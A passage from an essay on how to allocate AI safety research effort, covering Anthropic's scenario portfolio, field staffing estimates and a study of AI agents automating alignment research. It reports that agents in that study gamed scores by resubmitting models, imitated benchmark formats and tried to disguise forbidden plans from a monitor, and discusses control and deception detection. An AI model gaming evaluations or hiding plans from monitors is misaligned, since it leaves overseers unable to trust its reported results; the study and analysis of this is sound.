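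| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it | Safe ways to train powerful systems, which other developers can adopt |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Evidence that safety methods fail, and a warning to stop |

Anthropic expected research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. It hoped researchers could make progress by improving constitutional AI at the easier end of that scenario, while interpretability seemed most promising at the harder end.

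A portfolio should include some methods that work when the others fail, and Anthropic's case for interpretability is a good example. Anthropic expected that if its training methods succeeded, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models were deceiving everyone. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a "big, risky bet". Interpretability has produced at least one useful result, in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

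The weakness of the 2023 plan is that Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios and no budget for each kind of work. A company that put 95% of its safety staff on improving RLHF and 5% on everything else could also claim to have a portfolio. Parts of a portfolio can also work against each other. Anthropic builds leading models partly so that its researchers can study them, which may help a lot in the intermediate scenario but brings disaster closer in the pessimistic one. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off.

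Anthropic also promised to change its priorities as it learned more. By late 2025, according to the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, it had separate teams for interpretability, alignment evaluations, stress-testing, character, model welfare and control. Control means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to sabotage that work, and it wasn't among the six research directions Anthropic listed in 2023. One of those six was process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for sound steps rather than good results, but no team in the 2025 list has that name. In 2026 Anthropic added research by AI agents, and Amodei began to argue for slowing down. The company's work has changed a good deal, but the team names don't show how many people work on each problem or which evidence led to the changes.

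### Concentrating it

The argument from k / N applies to the field as a whole. A donor who pays three salaries hardly changes N anywhere, so she has little reason to copy the ideal split. Suppose the field should have 75 people on one agenda and 25 on another, but actually has 90 and 10. One more researcher is worth 3/90, or about 0.03, on the first and 1/10, or 0.1, on the second. She should give all her money to the second, even though it is less promising.

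Some projects also need a minimum size. If the detector takes three people and she instead pays for one person on each of three such projects, all three may go unfinished. Similarly, half the money for a large training run or a shared set of tools may buy much less than half the benefit.

People who believe strongly in one threat model have a further reason to concentrate their efforts. A donor who gives the optimistic scenario a 2% chance shouldn't spend a third of her budget on it just for balance. But she needs to be honest about where her confidence comes from, since the experts she might consult disagree so much.

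Spreading effort across agendas in order to learn helps only if people move when the results come in. If nobody ever leaves an agenda that disappoints, a portfolio just means funding everything indefinitely. The review estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse autoencoders and related methods in the year to November 2025, despite the results that led Google DeepMind's team to turn away from them. Some may have had good reasons to continue.

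### Where people work now

The review gives staffing estimates for many of its agendas, in full-time equivalents:

| Agenda | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (routine adjustment of models' outputs) | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that screen a model's inputs and outputs | More than 100 |
| Tests of what models can do | More than 100 |
| Attacking models to find faults | More than 100 |
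| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Theory of corrigibility | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment) | 3 |

Most of the largest groups do work that AI companies need anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to stop models from ignoring users or helping criminals, but not to prove theorems about corrigibility. Even so, safety teams make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five large companies in the review.

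These figures are too rough for fine comparisons. For control, the top of the range is ten times the bottom, so the estimated value of one more researcher would also vary tenfold. Arb Research used only public information, and the same people can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology*. For example, the entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff, so adding them together could count everyone twice. One of the ten, Dario Amodei, also runs a company, so he probably doesn't work on interpretability full time. A reader also found invented paper titles in one entry, which Arb has since replaced.

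Counts of the whole field have similar problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while staff in governance and other non-technical work grew fivefold. One reader found the analysis very useful but thought it left out dozens of organisations. If the estimates are roughly right, non-technical work has grown much faster, and donors who think of governance as the neglected half of the field may want to check whether it still is.

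Money is harder to trace. The review names funders but doesn't collect amounts. One exception is a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. That averages about $1.9 million per area, but the funder may value some areas more than others, and the call doesn't show which proposals eventually got money.

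The list of funders is more useful for estimating what would happen without the donor's money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving all fund work on lie detectors, so she might lower the chance that nobody else would build the detector she would fund from 50% to 25%. That halves the original estimate to about 0.019 points. The detector would then rank well below debate, unless she finds that other funders are about to pay for the same debate experiments.

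### When AI systems do the research

The next researcher on an agenda may be an AI agent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make models behave better. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model with a few billion parameters.

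The agents began with a survey of the literature. Each then proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would score 25%, because it gained 10 of the 40 points available. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's score on just one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

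For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in technical safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

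Chen and colleagues rightly say this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers submitted a proposal and never saw a result, whereas the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best score favours lucky ones. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it really was. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources.

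The price difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, against $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours each would cost $960 plus computing time, while eight hours from one researcher would cost $1,200. Even if the researchers would have done better in a fair comparison, a company can afford many more attempts by agents than by researchers.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't seem to help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began that way as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same papers, presumably nearly all written by humans. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that the agents still depend on what people have already discovered.

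In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the same ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% result is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but Chen and colleagues reported the same score that Sonnet was trying to raise. They also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

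### What is left for people

These results apply to failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues cite a paper in which Aleksandr Bowkis and others argue that automated researchers can be dangerous where people have to judge the work themselves, because flawed human judgement may let errors through. Three of that paper's four authors also worked on the safety case for debate, which is meant for such tasks.

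Automation may also help least with the failures that take longest to appear. The agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, one test takes as long as 144 half-hour tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which give quicker feedback.

A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In the others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor may have missed some cheating.

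Automation can make an agenda more likely to succeed and yet make a grant to it less valuable. Suppose that agents raise the chance of success from 20% to 60% in the donor's original estimate, but lower the chance that nobody else would do the work from 50% to 5%. The estimate becomes

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0001125

or about 0.011 points, less than a third of what it was. Human work on training methods for well-measured failures is probably losing value in this way. So is proposing new directions for that work, if agents do just as well without them.

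Other human work becomes more valuable because the agents need it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what they find. The quality of the benchmarks matters more when agents can try 150 methods on them in two days. People are also needed to look for failures that have no benchmark yet, to judge research that can't be scored, and to persuade companies to use a method that has drawbacks for them. Some of this work may soon be automated. For example, Chen and colleagues want to automate part of the search for new failures by training a model to predict them from the faults of earlier models.

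The donor's three researchers would be unwise to spend two years raising a detector's score on existing tests, since a team of agents might do that over a weekend. They could instead collect confirmed lies from models' real work and keep some hidden for later tests. Agents could then build and compare detectors, and the researchers would have a fair way to tell which ones work.
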